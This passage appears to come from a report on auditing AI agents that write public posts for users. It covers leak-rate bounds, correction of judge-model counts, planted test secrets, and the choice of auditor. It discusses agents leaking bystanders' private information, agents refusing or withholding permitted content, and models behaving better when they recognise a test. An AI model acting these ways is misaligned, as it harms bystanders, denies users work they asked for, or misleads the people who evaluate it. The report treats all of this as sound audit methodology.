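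The figures need careful interpretation for a personal agent, because reading private mail is part of its job. Maya's agent has to open the supplier's email to learn that the flour will be late. An auditor could reasonably ignore such reading and count only the private facts in the agent's context when it writes for the public. That count would show whether safeguards such as separated memory are working.

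### How many clean posts are enough?

Test accounts are artificial, so an audit also needs a random sample of real posts. Suppose an auditor reads 300 and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of a clean sample of *n* posts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Auditors usually report the highest rate that would still produce such a sample one time in 20, known as the 95% upper bound:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
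        p ≈ 3/n

For n = 300:   p ≈ 1%
At 48 posts a day:   48 × 365 × 1% ≈ 175 leaks a year
```

So a sample of 300 entries with no leaks is compatible with about 175 leaks a year from an agent that posts 48 times a day. That is the most Moltbook's nominal limit allowed, and few agents come near it. Maya's agent posts once a week, so at the same rate per post it would leak about once every two years. But it would take almost six years to write 300 entries.

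In practice, the auditor has to combine posts from many agents, preferably one from each. Three hundred posts from three agents would provide much less evidence than 300 posts from 300 agents, because an agent with a careless note in its memory may repeat the same leak. The combined result describes the average agent, so it can't show that Maya's agent follows the rule. Showing that the leak rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 posts without a leak.

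The auditor can save effort by reading more of the posts that mention people and fewer of the posts about software, then weighting the results to match the forum as a whole. Luo and colleagues suggest regularly showing users a sample of their own agents' posts. This would catch some embarrassing mistakes, but users are poor judges of leaks that hurt only other people.

All of this assumes that whoever reads the posts recognises every leak. If they notice only half, the bound for 300 clean posts rises from 1% to 2%.

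### Correcting a judge model's count

Nobody can read millions of posts, so a judge model will do most of the work. If people check samples of the posts it passed as well as those it flagged, the results can correct the total. The published rate of 14.0% in the Moltbook study by Luo and colleagues covers only high-confidence flags. Multiplying each group of posts by the share that people judged to be real disclosures gives:

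```
High-confidence flags      6,220 × 88.0% = 5,474
Medium-confidence flags    3,381 × 58.9% = 1,991
Unflagged posts           33,480 ×  1.7% =   569
Total                                      8,034

8,034 / 44,588 posts ≈ 18%
```

The published figure of 14.0% is a cautious estimate, as Luo and colleagues intended. It includes about 750 posts that disclosed nothing but leaves out about 2,560 that disclosed something. An auditor who wants to know how much harm occurred should use 18% instead.

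The three groups add up to 43,081 posts, 1,507 fewer than the total of 44,588. In an appendix, the researchers count 34,987 unflagged posts, which would include the missing ones, but they don't explain the difference. With that number, the corrected rate is still about 18%.

The estimate for unflagged posts is the least certain, because it depends on only six missed disclosures in a sample of 361. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 3.6%, which would put the overall rate between about 17% and 19%. The easiest way to improve the estimate would be to sample more unflagged posts.

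For bystanders, leaks may be rarer and false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose 100 posts in 10,000 contain a leak, and a judge catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. That makes 198 false alarms, so fewer than a third of the judge's flags would be real leaks. People would have to read every flagged post before anyone published a leak rate or accused a developer.

Knowing the secret in advance makes judging much easier. The judge that Das and colleagues used was given the true answer, and it raised no false alarms and missed almost nothing. Luo's judge was given only the post. The two judges did different jobs, but the contrast is a good reason to put much of an audit's effort into test accounts, where the auditor already knows the secrets.

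### Reporting leaks and omissions together

Refusals can make an agent look better than it is in PrivacyPeek, as they did in AgentCIBench, so Zhang and colleagues also calculated the PrivacyPeek rate for completed tasks alone. It was higher for all ten agents, rising from 27.8% to 30.8% for GPT-4.1.

A report on Maya's agent should therefore give at least these figures, with the number of posts behind each:

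| Figure | Calculation | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate | Posts with a forbidden fact ÷ all posts | The diary mentions chemotherapy |
| Over-withholding rate | Required facts missing or blurred ÷ all required facts | The diary omits the customer's review |
| Refusal rate | Entries the agent declines to write ÷ entries requested | The agent won't write about staff at all |
| Questions per post | Requests for approval ÷ all posts | Maya gets ten questions about one entry |

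Over-withholding is almost impossible to measure from real posts, because a reader can't see what the agent left out, so the auditor has to measure it with the planted facts. The auditor should also report serious leaks, such as the new address of someone in hiding, separately from trivial ones, such as a joke about an oven, because an average could hide a serious leak. Leak rates vary with the software around a model, so the report should name the exact versions of the model and the software.

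### Private files, silent bystanders and recognisable tests

The auditor often has to see the user's files to be sure that a real post contains a leak. A reader of the diary can't tell whether the news about the supplier came from a private email or a public fundraising page. But if Maya hands over her mailbox for an audit, a stranger can read her sister's messages, and Maya can't consent to that for her sister.

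One solution is to run the judge model on Maya's own computer and send the auditor only the counts. The auditor could test the judge on invented mailboxes first, but couldn't check its decisions on hers. Another solution is to plant an invented bystander in a real mailbox. With Maya's permission, the auditor emails her as a fictional egg supplier who mentions a fictional divorce, then checks whether the divorce appears in the diary. Maya would need to make sure her agent didn't place an order with the supplier. This method tests the agent in a realistic setting with a secret the auditor already knows, so the auditor never has to read anyone else's mail.

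Complaints can't replace audits. If one bystander in 20 saw the post about them, and one in five of those complained, 100 leaks would produce one complaint. A forum could raise that number by letting people without an account search its posts and report them, but a supplier who searches for their own name won't find a post that only calls them "our flour supplier". When an auditor confirms a serious leak, someone should tell the bystander, who may want the post removed before an employer or customer finds it.

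Models may also behave better in a test than in real use. A mailbox of 40 emails, each containing a serious secret, doesn't look real, and the unusual details that make a planted fact easy to trace can also make it look artificial. Auditors can reduce the problem by surrounding the secrets with years of ordinary correspondence. They can also use the same judge on test posts and similar real ones. If it finds leaks in 2% of the test posts and 6% of the real ones, the test is probably too easy or too obvious. It is still unknown how strongly models react to such cues in privacy tests. A developer could cause a similar distortion by training on a published test, so some of the cases should stay secret.

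### Who should carry out the audit?

| Auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can run thousands of tests before release and fix what fails | Gains little from publishing bad results |
| Platform | Has every post, including deleted ones | Can't see where the information came from |
| Outside auditor | Has no product to protect | Depends on the access that companies allow |
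| Regulator | Can demand records and order changes | Has limited staff and often starts from complaints |

Developers should test first, because they can correct a model before it embarrasses anyone. But a developer who writes the rule, chooses the cases and trains the judge can make almost any product look discreet. Publishing the rule and the judge's error rate would help outsiders spot this. Developers of free software like OpenClaw may also not know which model a user has connected or what the user has added to its instructions.

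Platforms are best placed to draw a random sample of posts, and they could give one to auditors without exposing anyone's mailbox. But they also have a reason not to check closely, since frank posts attract readers.

Outside auditors can examine commercial products without a company's help, but the work is slow. Data collection for FORGETMENOT, which covered five products with two invented users, took about 400 hours over two months and required working around defences against automated use. The study could not observe how the products store memories internally. An auditor paid by the developer and given internal access would see more, but might hesitate to publish a bad result. It would be reasonable for outside auditors to choose the cases and run the planted accounts, with a fixed right to publish.

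Regulators could make the others cooperate without having to read the posts themselves. They can require a forum to supply a sample and a developer to admit an auditor. They would need to order some of these audits at random, because an authority that waited for a complaint from Maya's supplier would probably never hear about the diary.
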